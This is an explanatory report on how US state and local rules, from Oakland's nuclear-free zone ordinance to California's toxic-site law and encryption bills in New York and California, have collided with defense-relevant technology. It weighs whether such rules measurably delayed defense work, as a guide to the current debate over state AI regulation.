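# State and Local Rules That Collided with Defense-Relevant Technology, and What the Record Implies for AI

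## How a state rule can reach defense work, and how to tell whether it slowed it

The federal government is responsible for defense in the United States, but it shares the power to make law with the states, which delegate some of theirs to counties and cities. The laboratories, shipyards, reactors and test ranges that supply the armed forces are in states, use their water and roads, and often belong to private companies that must obey state law. Since at least the Second World War, states and cities have made rules that reached this work, sometimes by accident and sometimes on purpose.

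Subnational regulation is any law, permit condition, ordinance or official order issued by a state, county or city. Defense-relevant technology is technology that the armed forces, intelligence agencies or the nuclear weapons program use or pay to develop, and the civilian technology they depend on. Much of it is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses.

The debate over artificial intelligence has raised the question of whether state and local regulation slows defense-relevant technology. President Trump warned states in late 2025 not to regulate AI, and six months later they were increasingly doing so, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The Justice Department (2026), asking to join a lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, said that laws like it "threaten national and economic security". GovTech's *Proposed Federal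 AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would set aside state laws on AI development for three years. Part of the case against state AI laws is that they will delay work the country needs. Older technologies offer decades of cases in which to look for such delays. Interpreting those cases requires a little constitutional law and a way to distinguish disputes that delayed work from disputes that did not.

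### Who may regulate what

States hold what lawyers call the police power, a general authority to govern for the health, safety and welfare of their residents. Zoning, building codes, workplace rules and water permits all come from it. The federal government has no such general power and acts under the powers listed in the Constitution, which include raising armies and maintaining a navy. When valid state or local laws conflict with federal law, the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes the federal law prevail. This displacement of state or local law is called preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, explains that courts look above all for what Congress intended, which may be explicit or implied.

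In express preemption, the plainest kind, Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate some subject. If Congress set a national standard for storing rocket fuel and barred states from setting their own, a state's stricter rule would no longer apply, however sensible it was. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, point out that under Supreme Court precedent Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates the private actors there. In practice, Congress has usually replaced the state rules it preempted with a federal rule.

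Field preemption requires no such sentence in the statute. It occurs when federal regulation of a subject is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that courts infer Congress left the states no room. Nuclear safety is one such field. If a state required reactor operators to take a state radiation examination as well as a federal one, the requirement would be invalid even if operators could easily pass both, because field preemption displaces even state rules that agree with federal ones. States can still regulate activities outside the field. As Adkins and colleagues recount, the Supreme Court in 2019 let stand a Virginia ban on mining uranium, the metal from which reactor fuel comes. Congress gave the federal nuclear regulator authority over the milling, transfer, use and disposal of uranium, but not over mining it on private land, so Virginia could block the first step in the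 supply.

Conflict preemption covers two situations. In the first, nobody can obey both laws. This would happen if a federal regulation required a contractor's coastal radar to transmit through the night and a county ordinance ordered all transmitters off at ten. In the second, obeying both is possible, but the state law is an obstacle to what Congress set out to achieve. This could happen if Congress told contractors to finish testing a radar on every coast within a year and one state allowed only an hour of testing a month. Judges disagree about how freely courts should infer Congress's purposes. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch have argued for abandoning this second branch, though theirs was still a minority view when Adkins and colleagues wrote. Courts sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers, and sometimes ignore that presumption. So a contractor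 often cannot be sure whether a court will find that a state rule hindering its work is preempted, and it may have to comply or stop work during the litigation.

Under the separate doctrine of intergovernmental immunity, a state may not regulate the federal government directly, or discriminate against it or those who deal with it. Suppose a state charged an Army contractor a yearly fee for each of its explosives storage sites but charged mining companies nothing for identical sites. That fee would be invalid unless the mining companies had to pay it too, in which case the state could charge it even if the contractor passed the cost on to the Army.

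The Supreme Court stated the current rule in *United States v. Washington* (2022). In 2018 Washington State made it easier for contract workers cleaning up Hanford, a former nuclear weapons site, to win compensation for illness. The law covered only people working for the United States. The federal government pays those claims and estimated that $17 million to $37 million was at stake. The Court unanimously struck down the law. By then Washington had passed a broader version covering anyone working at a radiological hazardous waste facility, and the Court did not decide how that version affected the old claims. Congress can also waive the federal government's immunity, but it must do so clearly.

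### Three routes into defense work

A state's most direct route is to apply its own law to a private contractor. A company does not become part of the government by working for it, and the Supreme Court applied that principle in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). In 2016, a suicide bomber employed at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan badly injured a soldier, Winston Hencely. Hencely sued Fluor, the contractor responsible for supervising the bomber, for negligence under South Carolina law. Fluor argued that federal law preempts such suits in a war zone. The Court rejected that argument six to three, holding that states may regulate and tax federal contractors as they would any private company unless Congress has provided otherwise. It relied in part on a wartime decision from 1943 that let Pennsylvania apply its milk-price rules to a dairy supplying soldiers on a base, because Congress had shown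 no intent to exempt contractors.

Contractors still have a narrow defense, which generally applies when the conduct at issue is exactly what the government ordered. In a 1988 case that the Supreme Court discussed at length, the father of a drowned Marine pilot argued that a helicopter's escape hatch should have opened inward, but the federal contract required it to open outward. The manufacturer could not satisfy both the contract and the duty the father asserted. If the contract had not specified how the hatch opened, state law would generally have applied. Justice Alito, dissenting in *Hencely*, argued instead that no state law may intrude on combat-related operations, whether or not Congress has legislated, because the Constitution gives the power to make war to the federal government alone.

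A state can also enforce or invoke a federal statute. The supremacy of federal law does not protect the Pentagon in that case, because the rule is itself federal and Congress gave the state a part in applying it. *Exemptions for Military Activities in Federal Environmental Laws* (Meltz 2002) explains that several federal pollution statutes subject military activities to state and local requirements as well as federal ones. Two other powers come up often in defense disputes. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them, and a state can sue to enforce this environmental review. The Coastal Zone Management Act lets a state object to federal activities that conflict with its coastal program, through a process called coastal consistency review.

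Congress wrote exemptions into many of these laws. Bearden (2008), in *Exemptions from Environmental Law for the Department of Defense*, listed six statutes under which the President may exempt a federal activity in the "paramount interest of the United States". The statutes contain no criteria for that judgment. Most exemptions in federal environmental law last a year or two and can be renewed. The Pentagon has objected that seeking exemptions case by case is onerous when it trains constantly on hundreds of installations. Still, where a law allows an exemption, the length of a delay depends partly on whether a president grants one.

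The remaining route is for a state to refuse the federal government the use of its land, water, police or universities. Suppose the Air Force wants to build an engine test stand that needs a lease on state land and a connection to a city's water main. If the state refuses the lease and the city refuses the connection, there may be no regulation for a court to strike down. The Air Force can look for another site or truck the water in, but either would take extra time or money.

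### Four questions

A rule's legality and the delay it causes have to be assessed separately, because an unlawful rule can stop work for a year before a court strikes it down, and a lawful one may cause no delay. Four questions help establish whether a rule slowed the work.

1. Was the rule in force? A bill that died in committee, or an ordinance whose effective date had not arrived, cannot have ordered anyone to stop.
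2. Did it reach defense work? Some rules exempt federal contractors, or cover only civilian sales.
3. Did dated work stop or move? The evidence here is a shipping log, a stop-work order, a test calendar or something else with dates on it.
4. Did the loss survive workarounds and spare time in the schedule? A workaround is a change of place, method or schedule that lets defense work continue despite a restriction.

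Total float, or slack, is the time an activity can slip before the program's estimated finish date moves, according to *Best Practice 7* in the scheduling guidance of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The activities with the least slack generally lie on the critical path, which GAO's *Ten Best Practices* defines as the longest path through the sequence of activities. A stoppage on that path usually delays the whole program, but slack may absorb the same stoppage elsewhere.

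Measured delay is the time between the date on which a defense task finished and the date on which it would have finished without the state or local rule, as dated records show it. For a single stoppage with nothing else going wrong, the arithmetic is

measured delay = stoppage − time recovered by workarounds − slack,

or zero if the result is negative. Suppose a state orders a contractor to stop testing a missile's guidance unit on January 1 and lifts the order on July 1. The rest of the missile was not going to be ready for the unit until four months after the tests were due to end. Six months of stoppage less four months of slack makes two months of measured delay. If the contractor had rented a test stand in another state from the start of May, the stoppage would have shrunk to four months, the slack would have absorbed all of it, and the measured delay would have been zero.

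A rule can cost money even when the measured delay is zero. The contractor would still have paid the rent, and the Hanford claims ran to millions of dollars but did not concern the date of any cleanup task. The slack figure may also be wrong. GAO's *Common Barriers to Valid Float* warns that missing activities or muddled logic in a schedule can make a task look as though it can slip when it cannot. If the four months of slack in the missile example came from such a schedule, the true delay was longer than two months.

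### Where the evidence misleads

Officials' forecasts of harm are easy to find and are often mistaken for evidence that harm occurred. Starting with its fiscal year 2003 proposals, the Department of Defense asked Congress for relief from six environmental laws that it argued could restrict or delay training. Congress granted exemptions from three of them but not from the Clean Air Act, the Solid Waste Disposal Act or the law on hazardous-waste cleanup. The three refusals are more instructive, because once Congress grants an exemption, it is hard to learn whether the law would have caused the predicted harm. In July 2007 the department repeated that it needed the remaining exemptions but, as Bearden noted, did not demonstrate how those laws had affected readiness. The department's forecast may still have been correct, but it is not a substitute for a dated record of the laws' effects.

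Causes also overlap. Suppose that in the missile example a late supplier would have kept the contractor from resuming testing before June 1 even without the state's order. The tests would then have slipped five months, the slack would have absorbed four, and the program would have finished one month late. With the order it finished two months late, so the measured delay is one month. An official could honestly report the episode as a six-month stoppage, a two-month slip or a one-month delay.

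Secret defense programs leave thin records, which can make it hard to tell whether a state rule slowed them. The Supreme Court's *General Dynamics Corporation v. United States* (2011) concerned the A-12, a Navy stealth aircraft whose contract the government had terminated for default. The contractors claimed that the government had caused their failure to perform by not sharing what it knew, and the Justice Department told the Court that the state-secrets privilege had precluded litigation of that claim. The justices left both sides where they had stood on the day they filed suit, so the government did not get back the $1.35 billion it sought. The dispute was between the federal government and its own contractors, and even then no court could safely settle what had gone wrong. If a state rule held up a similarly secret program, there might be no public date from which to measure the delay,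 and it would be just as hard to contradict an official who wrongly blamed a state rule.

When a company reads a state's liability law and decides not to bid, there is no lawsuit or stop-work order, so a search for dated stoppages will miss it. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) reports a related concern from the *Hencely* dissent, that exposure to liability could undermine the government's use of contractors for combat-related tasks. According to the majority opinion, the Department of Defense warned contractors in 2008 that existing law held them accountable for their employees' negligence, yet Fluor was at work in Bagram eight years later. But federal appeals courts had given contractors wider protection in 2009 and 2014, so Fluor may have thought the risk was small, and the case would not have included a company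 that the risk had kept out of Afghanistan. Evidence of deterrence has to come from counts, such as the number of bidders or tests before and after a rule.

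## Court rulings: nuclear-free zones, trade sanctions and surveillance inquiries

Lawsuits leave a public record of when a city adopted a rule, when the federal government sued and when a judge ruled. Anyone can compare those dates with the day defense work would have had to stop. In the best-known American case, from Oakland, California, the judge ruled before that day.

### Oakland's ban on nuclear weapons work

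In the 1980s scores of American cities and counties declared themselves nuclear-free zones, rejecting nuclear weapons and in some cases reactors or radioactive materials. Oakland joined them on November 8, 1988, when 57 percent of its voters approved Measure T. The measure banned reactors, the production of nuclear weapons and their components, and the storage of hazardous radioactive materials. It barred the city from buying from or investing in companies that knowingly did nuclear weapons work, unless it had no reasonable alternative. Anyone moving nuclear weapons or hazardous radioactive materials through the streets had to give notice (45 days, according to Oakland Wiki's *Measure T*). *The Constitutionality of Oakland's Nuclear Free Zone Ordinance* (Nevins 1990) points out that the measure counted government agencies among the "persons" it regulated, so it applied to the Navy as well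 as to private companies.

Oakland was an awkward place for a nuclear-free zone law because federal agencies supported nuclear weapons work there. The Los Angeles Times' *Oakland Set for Showdown With Washington Over Nuclear-Free Zone* reported that the city contained a naval depot that stocked non-nuclear spare parts for nuclear weapons and an Energy Department office that oversaw weapons design at the nearby Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Five nuclear-powered ships, including two aircraft carriers, were based next door in Alameda, and a shipyard to the north serviced nuclear submarines. The Roanoke Times' *U.S. Government Attacks Oakland Anti-Nuclear Law* (1990) reported that the law might force the Navy to end its work in the city within two years and the Energy Department office to close.

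Most of Oakland's politicians had not supported the nuclear-free zone ordinance, but in May 1989 the city notified the federal government that it would try to enforce the law. The Justice Department sued on September 6, the first time it had challenged a local nuclear-free zone. It argued that the Constitution gives only the federal government the power to provide for defense, and that two federal statutes, on atomic energy and on the transport of hazardous materials, preempted the ordinance. In its complaint, the department said the law "seriously undermines the ability of the United States Navy" to supply and repair its Pacific fleet.

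District Judge John Vukasin ruled for the federal government at the end of April 1990, almost eighteen months after the vote, and issued a written opinion on August 23. The order blocked every substantive part of the ordinance, but Oakland could still put up nuclear-free signs at its borders and limit its holdings of federal securities. Vukasin found the ordinance so "all-encompassing" that it could not avoid conflict with federal authority, and held that its purpose and effect were to interfere with the common defense. Massachusetts's highest court had upheld a Cambridge ban on testing nerve agents five years earlier, but Vukasin treated that ban as a narrow health rule and Oakland's ordinance as an attempt to change national nuclear policy.

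Vukasin also thought that the actual interference with the federal government would be small and would not by itself pose an insurmountable risk to national security, but he still ruled against the ordinance. The government had asked for summary judgment, which a judge grants without a trial when the material facts are not in dispute. The Justice Department therefore won without having to prove that any ship or shipment had been late.

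It would have had trouble proving it. The ban on weapons work never took effect, since its two-year grace period still had about three months left when Vukasin signed the written order. A physicist who did classified weapons work for the government at home in Oakland had sued the city separately, with help from the Pacific Legal Foundation. That suit challenged the coming ban, as well as requirements to file a yearly report describing the secret work and to post a sign outside the house saying that nuclear weapons work went on there.

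Other clauses had begun to operate. According to the Center for Innovative Diplomacy's *Bulletin of Municipal Foreign Policy* (1990), the April ruling forced Oakland to resume signing contracts with weapons makers and to lift its restrictions on storing and moving nuclear materials. The only specific disruption alleged involves a 21-ton shipment of radioactive material bound for South Korea in December 1989. Henry Hughes, who helped run the local nuclear-free coalition, claimed that the government sent it from an East Coast port through the Panama Canal instead of through Oakland because it feared bad publicity. If so, the cargo took a much longer route. But Hughes had an interest in showing that the law worked, and the account includes no arrival dates and does not connect the cargo with the American armed forces.

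The city council planned to appeal but then decided not to. Some people who had never been parties to the case tried to appeal in the city's place, and in March 1992 the Ninth Circuit, in an opinion by Judge Schroeder, rejected their attempt on procedural grounds. That June the council voted 9–0 for a replacement ordinance. The new ordinance (City of Oakland, 1992) exempted the federal government and let weapons work continue on any land that the federal or state government owned or leased. A private company doing weapons work elsewhere in the city needed a permit or had to stop within 120 days of the ordinance taking effect. The maximum fine for a first offense was $100.

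### Zones with nothing to ban, and two lost elections

Nuclear Free America, a Baltimore group that tracked the movement, counted about 164 zones in 1989. Few of them could have slowed weapons work. Many were far from any base or defense contractor, and some had no legal force or would take effect only if a sister city in the Soviet Union made the same declaration. In Malibu, the honorary mayor, the actor Martin Sheen, simply announced one. Chicago's 1986 ordinance gave private companies two years to phase out nuclear weapons work, but Nevins reports that a formal survey of more than 300 Chicago firms with federal contracts found none doing such work. A count of local laws on nuclear weapons would therefore greatly exaggerate their reach.

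In November 1983, voters in Cambridge, Massachusetts, rejected an ordinance that would have made it a crime to develop, test or produce nuclear weapons or their components in the city, with fines of up to $5,000 and up to 60 days in jail for each violation. Physics Today's *Cambridge nixes ban on nuclear-weapons activity*, published two months later, counted 31 nuclear-free communities, ten of them with binding rules, and noted that only the Cambridge measure had threatened to disrupt weapons work already under way.

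The main target of the proposed ban on nuclear-weapons development in Cambridge, Massachusetts, was the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory, which designed guidance systems for the MX and Trident II missiles. The Christian Science Monitor's *Initiative to halt local nuclear-weapons development fails in Cambridge, Mass* (1983) put the lab's Pentagon contracts at $100 million and estimated that the ban would have affected 1,500 of its 1,800 employees. Ernest May, the Harvard historian who led the opposition, said the ban would have outlawed even some teaching about arms control. An organizer of the measure replied that it exempted basic research.

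In early summer, a poll that Draper commissioned had found that voters favored the measure two to one. Draper then organized a group called Citizens Against Research Bans, which hired public-relations consultants and recruited professors from Harvard and MIT. The presidents of both universities publicly opposed the measure. The Harvard Crimson's *Corporations Helped Halt Nuclear Free Cambridge* (1983) reported that the group had raised $540,000, half of it from outside Massachusetts, while the measure's supporters had raised about $35,000. The measure lost by 17,331 votes to 11,667.

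Draper officials had said the laboratory would leave the city if the ban passed, according to another article in The Harvard Crimson (1983). They had a stake in the outcome, but their forecast was plausible, and it indicates that the laboratory would have worked around the ban by moving. The ordinance allowed two years for converting weapons work to other uses, so Draper would have had until late 1985 to find a building in another town. Moving 1,500 people and their equipment would have been expensive. It is impossible to tell whether a missile would have been late, because that depends on how much of the move the laboratory could have finished before the deadline and how much slack the missile programs had.

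Much the same thing happened in Alameda County, which includes Oakland and the Livermore laboratory. In June 1990 its voters rejected a ban on designing nuclear weapons by 145,674 to 71,047. Opponents spent over $600,000 and supporters $55,000. Across the two elections, opponents spent more than $1.1 million, and AT&T and Rockwell International contributed to both campaigns. That spending was a real cost of local regulation even though neither rule came into force, but it was small compared with Draper's contracts alone.

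In 1985, state courts blocked a proposed amendment to New York City's charter before it could become law. The amendment would have restricted the city's power to approve the use of its land or money for military nuclear facilities, at a time when the Navy planned to base a battleship on Staten Island. An intermediate appellate court held that a city may not hinder the deployment of weapons because of fears for its residents' safety, even sincere ones. New York's highest court upheld the result on state-law grounds without deciding the constitutional question, so the lower court's broad language about defense did not become binding precedent.

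### Purchasing rules and trade sanctions

Only about 15 of the zones restricted what their governments could buy. Companies that made nuclear weapons parts also made ordinary goods, so the restrictions mostly inconvenienced the cities. Takoma Park, Maryland, phased out police cars from General Motors. Oakland could not buy Westinghouse light bulbs. The Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1988) reported that one California city waived its law so it could buy six police radios and parts from General Electric and Motorola, after staff warned that the lives of narcotics officers depended on them. An official there complained that investigating suppliers took far more work than anyone had imagined.

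Oakland's replacement ordinance softened its purchasing ban to a 5 percent preference for other bidders on sealed bids, with an exception for some contracts if the preference would cost the city $10,000 or more. The rules for contracts without competitive bidding were stricter. For two decades they seem to have caused little trouble. In 2013 Oakland hired Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a large defense contractor, to build a surveillance center. The East Bay Express' *Oakland Surveillance Contractor Lied On Official Documents* used city emails to reconstruct what followed. SAIC asked for a waiver of the nuclear-free rule. A waiver required a public council vote, and an official had warned that further delay could cost the city and its port $2.9 million in Homeland Security money. City staff ruled out the waiver, and the company signed a form stating that it did no nuclear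 weapons work.

SAIC had been doing nuclear weapons work for years. After a journalist discussed its weapons contracts on the radio that July, the city's compliance office investigated and found the company in breach of the rule. The council then reopened the contract for the center's second phase to the earlier bidders. The head of the compliance office wrote that the city had never before faced a challenge under the rule or needed a waiver. The only project the rule is known to have disrupted was therefore a local surveillance system that the federal government was helping to pay for. SAIC's nuclear business continued. In May of that year, the Navy had awarded it a $370,000 contract for work on nuclear command messaging.

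Lawyers had doubted from the start that cities could use their purchases this way. Borchers and Dauer (1988), in *Taming the New Breed of Nuclear Free Zone Ordinances*, argued that the bans violated laws requiring cities to accept the lowest responsible bid. They also considered the bans a form of weapons regulation, which the Atomic Energy Act preempts, and an intrusion on federal control of military and foreign affairs. But in September 1989 Maryland's highest court upheld Baltimore ordinances that withdrew city pension money from companies tied to South Africa. It found no conflict with the sanctions Congress had passed in 1986, and called the ordinances' effect on South Africa minimal and indirect.

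Michael Shuman, president of the Center for Innovative Diplomacy, liked the result but called its logic "abominable". He wrote that cities had divested precisely because they wanted to affect South Africa, just as Oakland's voters wanted to make the arms race more expensive. Yet lawyers for the nuclear-free movement had advised cities to present their ordinances as local health and safety measures and to argue in court that any effect on national policy was speculative.

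Shuman's complaint affects how all of these rulings should be read. If judges tend to uphold local rules that barely affect federal policy and strike down those that affect it directly, the surviving rules will look harmless partly because judges have removed the others. The surviving rules therefore don't show that a state rule could not seriously slow defense work if nobody challenged it.

In 1996 Massachusetts restricted its agencies' purchases from companies that did business in Burma, then under military rule. Three months later Congress passed its own sanctions and authorized the President to tighten or lift them as conditions in Burma changed. Four years after the state law was enacted, the Supreme Court unanimously held in *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) that federal law preempted it because it was an obstacle to Congress's plan. A president who wanted to reward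 Burma for reforms could not do so fully while Massachusetts went on penalizing companies for doing business there.

In *Crosby*, the Court protected the President's bargaining power, and the case did not involve a weapons program. The decision rested on the federal sanctions against Burma, so it did not invalidate every purchasing rule with a political aim, and Oakland was still applying such a rule thirteen years later.

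### California's reactors and a contaminated laboratory

A state does better in court when it can point to an interest of its own. In 1976 California prohibited new nuclear power plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their high-level waste permanently. The utility Pacific Gas & Electric argued that the Atomic Energy Act preempted the moratorium. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation & Development* (1982) and ruled for California in *PG & E v. State Energy Comm'n* (1983). The decision was unanimous, and it surprised many observers, according to *California Need Not Go Nuclear* (Tarlock, 1983).

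The Atomic Energy Act lets only the federal government regulate radiation safety, but states keep their traditional authority to decide whether they need more power plants and what electricity should cost. California said it adopted its moratorium on new reactors because running them with nowhere to put the spent fuel could be expensive. The Supreme Court accepted this as the law's purpose, although legislators may well have worried about safety too. The plants would have sold electricity to the public, so the moratorium did not delay defense work. But it did stop construction of a technology that the federal government regulated and encouraged, and no court lifted it.

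Oakland's ordinance had cited the city's economic well-being too. Nevins criticized Vukasin for not asking whether that gave the city a permissible motive, and thought a judge more reluctant to find preemption might uphold an equally broad law. Nevins's view is hard to accept for the clauses that bound the Navy and the Energy Department, because a state or city may not regulate the federal government directly, whatever its motive. It is more plausible for the clauses covering private companies on private land, which are roughly the ones the council kept in 1992.

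The rule against direct regulation decided a later California case, *The Boeing Company v. Raphael*, over the Santa Susana Field Laboratory outside Los Angeles. The federal government and its contractors began testing nuclear reactors and rocket engines there, including engines for ballistic missiles, shortly after the Second World War. A reactor partly melted down in 1959, more than 500,000 gallons of solvent contaminated the ground, and workers disposed of some toxic waste by shooting the barrels with shotguns until they exploded. The Ninth Circuit's opinion recounts this history (Kleinfeld, 2014). Boeing owned most of the site and was cleaning up the radioactive part of the site for the Energy Department.

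In 2003 the department adopted a plan to make the land safe for industry, recreation or suburban housing. California considered the plan inadequate and in October 2007 passed Senate Bill 990, which in effect required the site to be clean enough for a subsistence farmer who ate only what grew or grazed there. The law made it a crime to sell or lease any of the site until it met that standard. State officials did not dispute that cleaning the groundwater to that level could take 50,000 years.

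Boeing sued and won in the district court in April 2011. The Ninth Circuit affirmed the decision on September 19, 2014, almost seven years after the law passed. The law was invalid because it replaced the cleanup standard in a federal contract with the state's own, and so regulated the Energy Department directly. It also discriminated against the federal government and its contractor, since California did not require such a standard anywhere else. As in the Hanford dispute that the Supreme Court later decided, the state had written a special rule for one federal site. The Ninth Circuit had already applied the ban on such discrimination in a case about Arcata. In 2008, Arcata and another small California city had tried to fine military recruiters for approaching minors (Courthouse News).

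Research at Santa Susana had ended before California acted in 2007. The Energy Department stopped its nuclear work there in the 1980s, and the last military and NASA rocket research stopped in 2006. The bill could have slowed only the cleanup, and even there its separate effect is hard to find because the cleanup was already behind. The district court's opinion, published in the Environmental Law Reporter (2011), described the bill as a response to the "incredibly slow pace" of the work. In May 2007, five months before the bill passed, a federal judge in another lawsuit had also barred the Energy Department from transferring the main radioactive area until it completed a full environmental impact statement.

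California got some of what it wanted through negotiation. In 2010 the Energy Department and NASA agreed to state orders that set a radioactive cleanup standard for soil in certain areas. In May 2022 the state announced strict cleanup protocols for Boeing's share of the site, according to CalEPA's *California holds Boeing accountable for cleanup at toxic Santa Susana Field Laboratory* (2022). The federal government and its contractor bargained with the state even though they could escape a state statute in court.

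Congress can also overturn a local victory. Kleinfeld recounts that in 1965 the Ninth Circuit let a municipality prohibit power lines that the Atomic Energy Commission, the forerunner of the Energy Department, wanted to build for its own activities. Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act that year to clarify that the relevant section gave state and local agencies no power to restrict the commission. Congress acted faster than the courts did in Oakland or at Santa Susana.

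### What the judges did not have to measure

How long a rule survived is a poor guide to the harm it did. Senate Bill 990 lasted three and a half years before its first defeat, about twice as long as Oakland's Measure T, but there was no research left for it to interrupt. Measure T was potentially far more disruptive, but because of a grace period, its worst effects were not due until after the ruling. A rule with the same reach and no grace period could have stopped work for a year and a half, unless a judge had suspended it.

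Court files also omit what companies lost while waiting for a ruling. The Supreme Court upheld California's reactor moratorium seven years after the state enacted it. A utility choosing between a reactor and a coal plant in 1979 had to guess the outcome, and a weapons contractor looking for a new site in 1989 would have had to make a similar guess about Oakland and the towns that might copy it.

Some evidence suggests that contractors took the risk seriously. In March 1990 Nuclear Free America released leaked memoranda from the Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group whose members included 40 of the largest nuclear weapons producers. The association had lobbied the deputy defense secretary and the energy secretary for a crackdown on nuclear-free zones. It welcomed the suit against Oakland but thought that a court victory alone would not protect its members, so it wanted an immediate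 executive order overriding the local laws. But lobbying is inexpensive, and a trade group has reason to seek protection from even a remote threat. The memoranda are good evidence that contractors were worried, but weaker evidence that the zones harmed them, because they mention no plant that moved or contract that a member declined.

The suit may also have deterred other cities. Nevins expected the expense of fighting the federal government to discourage them from passing laws as strong as Oakland's, and the director of Nuclear Free America suspected that the government had sued for that reason. The movement continued at first. In June 1990, about six weeks after Vukasin's ruling, voters in Nevada County, California, approved the country's 170th nuclear-free zone. On the same day, Marin County, which already had one, refused to close the loophole that let it buy weapons makers' products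 through third parties.

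## Bills and ordinances on encryption, drones and support for surveillance

Most proposals to regulate a technology never become law, so they never reach a judge. Legislatures still record when a member introduced each bill, how it changed and where it stopped, so anyone can check how close it came to affecting defense work. Since 2015, legislators in New York, California and Florida have introduced bills to guarantee the police access to locked phones or encrypted messages, and all of those bills failed. The restriction that got furthest came from a New Mexico judge in August 2026, without any new law.

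### Why a phone maker cannot safely keep a key

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Armies and governments were once its main users, but civilian phones and online payments now also rely on it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Bill Analysis* (2016), Apple announced in 2014 that its new operating system would encrypt nearly everything stored on a phone by default. Apple held no key, and only the user's passcode would open the phone. To obey an order to decrypt a phone, Apple would have to build a second way in, either by storing a copy of every phone's key or by writing software to bypass the passcode. Anyone who stole or discovered that second way in, including a foreign intelligence service, could use it, because the phone cannot check for a warrant. *Keys Under Doormats*, a 2015 report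 by computer scientists that the committee quoted, warned that such access would also force developers to abandon "forward secrecy", the practice of changing keys so that a thief who breaks in later cannot read old messages.

Default encryption kept the police from getting evidence. Between September 2014 and October 2015, the Manhattan District Attorney's office could not carry out 111 search warrants because the phones ran Apple's new operating system. California's police chiefs said a warrant for such a phone was as useful as "a search warrant for a brick".

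The federal government had interests on both sides of the encryption dispute. In early 2016 the FBI went to court to make Apple write software that would open an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino, California, mass shooting. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case in March after a third party unlocked the phone. Apple told the California committee that the same encryption helps keep criminals out of public utilities and government agencies. A state rule requiring decryption could therefore have helped one federal agency investigate a crime but made another agency's phones easier to break into.

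### The controls that did bind came from Washington

In 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper Chip, a government-designed microchip that would encrypt telephone calls but let law enforcement and intelligence agencies listen. Privacy advocates and industry leaders objected, and the proposal collapsed after the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a flaw in it in May 1994. Officials then promoted schemes in which a government-approved third party would hold a key to every device, but those also failed.

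Federal export controls on encryption, adopted partly to preserve the government's access to communications, had more effect. They led American companies to sell weaker versions of their encrypted products overseas and shut the companies out of some foreign markets, according to an Open Technology Institute history that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted. By 1999 the White House had removed nearly all the restrictions on retail products. The estimates of lost sales, which ran to billions of dollars, were projections, but companies did ship the weaker products.

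The government's forecasts from the same decade were poor. In 1992 an FBI unit warned that within three years at most 40 percent of what its wiretaps picked up would be intelligible, and that in the worst case all of it would be useless. *Keys Under Doormats* reported that this did not happen, and that law enforcement could conduct surveillance more effectively by 2015 than in 1992.

### New York and California, 2015–2018

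On June 8, 2015, Assemblyman Matthew Titone introduced a New York bill that would have required manufacturers or operating system providers to be able to unlock any smartphone sold or leased in the state. The fine for noncompliance would have been $2,500 per device (MacRumors, 2016). The bill was to cover phones sold from January 1, 2016, but that date passed without a vote (SC Media, *N.Y. State bill calling for smartphone backdoors still in play*). Titone moved the date to 2017, but the amended bill never left the Assembly's consumer affairs committee (New York State Senate, *Assembly Bill A8093A*, 2015). He tried again in March 2017 with a start date of January 2018. The new bill died after returning to the same committee (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2017).

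California's bill moved faster and failed sooner. Assemblyman Jim Cooper, a former sheriff's deputy, introduced it in January 2016. According to Fortune (2016), the original version would have barred phone makers from encrypting users' data by default. Cooper then amended it to impose a $2,500 civil penalty each time a company could not decrypt a phone under a state court order. The privacy committee heard testimony on April 12 but took no vote. The California Legislature's *Complete Bill History* (2016) shows no further action before the bill expired on November 30.

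The two penalties look alike but would have worked very differently. New York's fine would have applied to every noncompliant phone, so a company that sold 100,000 of them would have owed $250 million and would have had to redesign its product or leave the state. California's fine would have applied only after a court order failed, and only once per phone. For the 111 warrants that failed in Manhattan, it would have totaled $277,500. A large company might have paid that and kept its encryption, although the California bill also left room for other legal penalties.

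Neither bill was aimed at the armed forces. New York's bill covered phones sold at retail in the state or shipped to a consumer there, so a soldier who bought a phone in a shop near an Army base in New York would have had a less secure one. Phones the Army bought in bulk and issued to its staff might have fallen outside the definition, but if the manufacturer had redesigned its whole product line to satisfy New York, those phones would have been less secure too. This is the most plausible way the bills could have harmed national security, and the harm would have been a loss of security rather than a delay.

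The California committee's staff also doubted that the bill would help the police much. A criminal could install encryption software from another source, or a modified operating system from an overseas company that California could not penalize. The phone's manufacturer might then have had to pay a penalty for failing to break software it had never seen. Technology companies opposed to the bill warned that they would have to stop customers from installing such software, which "would cripple innovation". The bill never passed, so their prediction was never tested.

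### The federal bill to preempt them

On February 10, 2016, while both state bills were pending, Representative Ted Lieu of California and three colleagues introduced a bill to stop states from making such rules. The U.S. House of Representatives' *ENCRYPT Act of 2016* (2016) would have barred states and cities from requiring or even requesting that companies weaken a product's security or keep the ability to decrypt it. It would also have stopped states from banning a product for using encryption. The bill covered products and services available to the general public, so it would have protected a phone that a soldier bought in a shop but not a radio built only for the Army.

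The sponsors' case closely resembled the current case against state AI laws. In a press release, the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu (2016) called fifty different encryption standards "a recipe for disaster" that would make American innovators less competitive. The sponsors also said that a patchwork of state requirements would undermine national security, according to Route Fifty's *Bill seeks to prevent patchwork of state encryption rules* (2016). Their technical argument was good, since a phone built to satisfy the most demanding state could be weaker everywhere. But no patchwork existed yet, because the only two state bills were still in committee.

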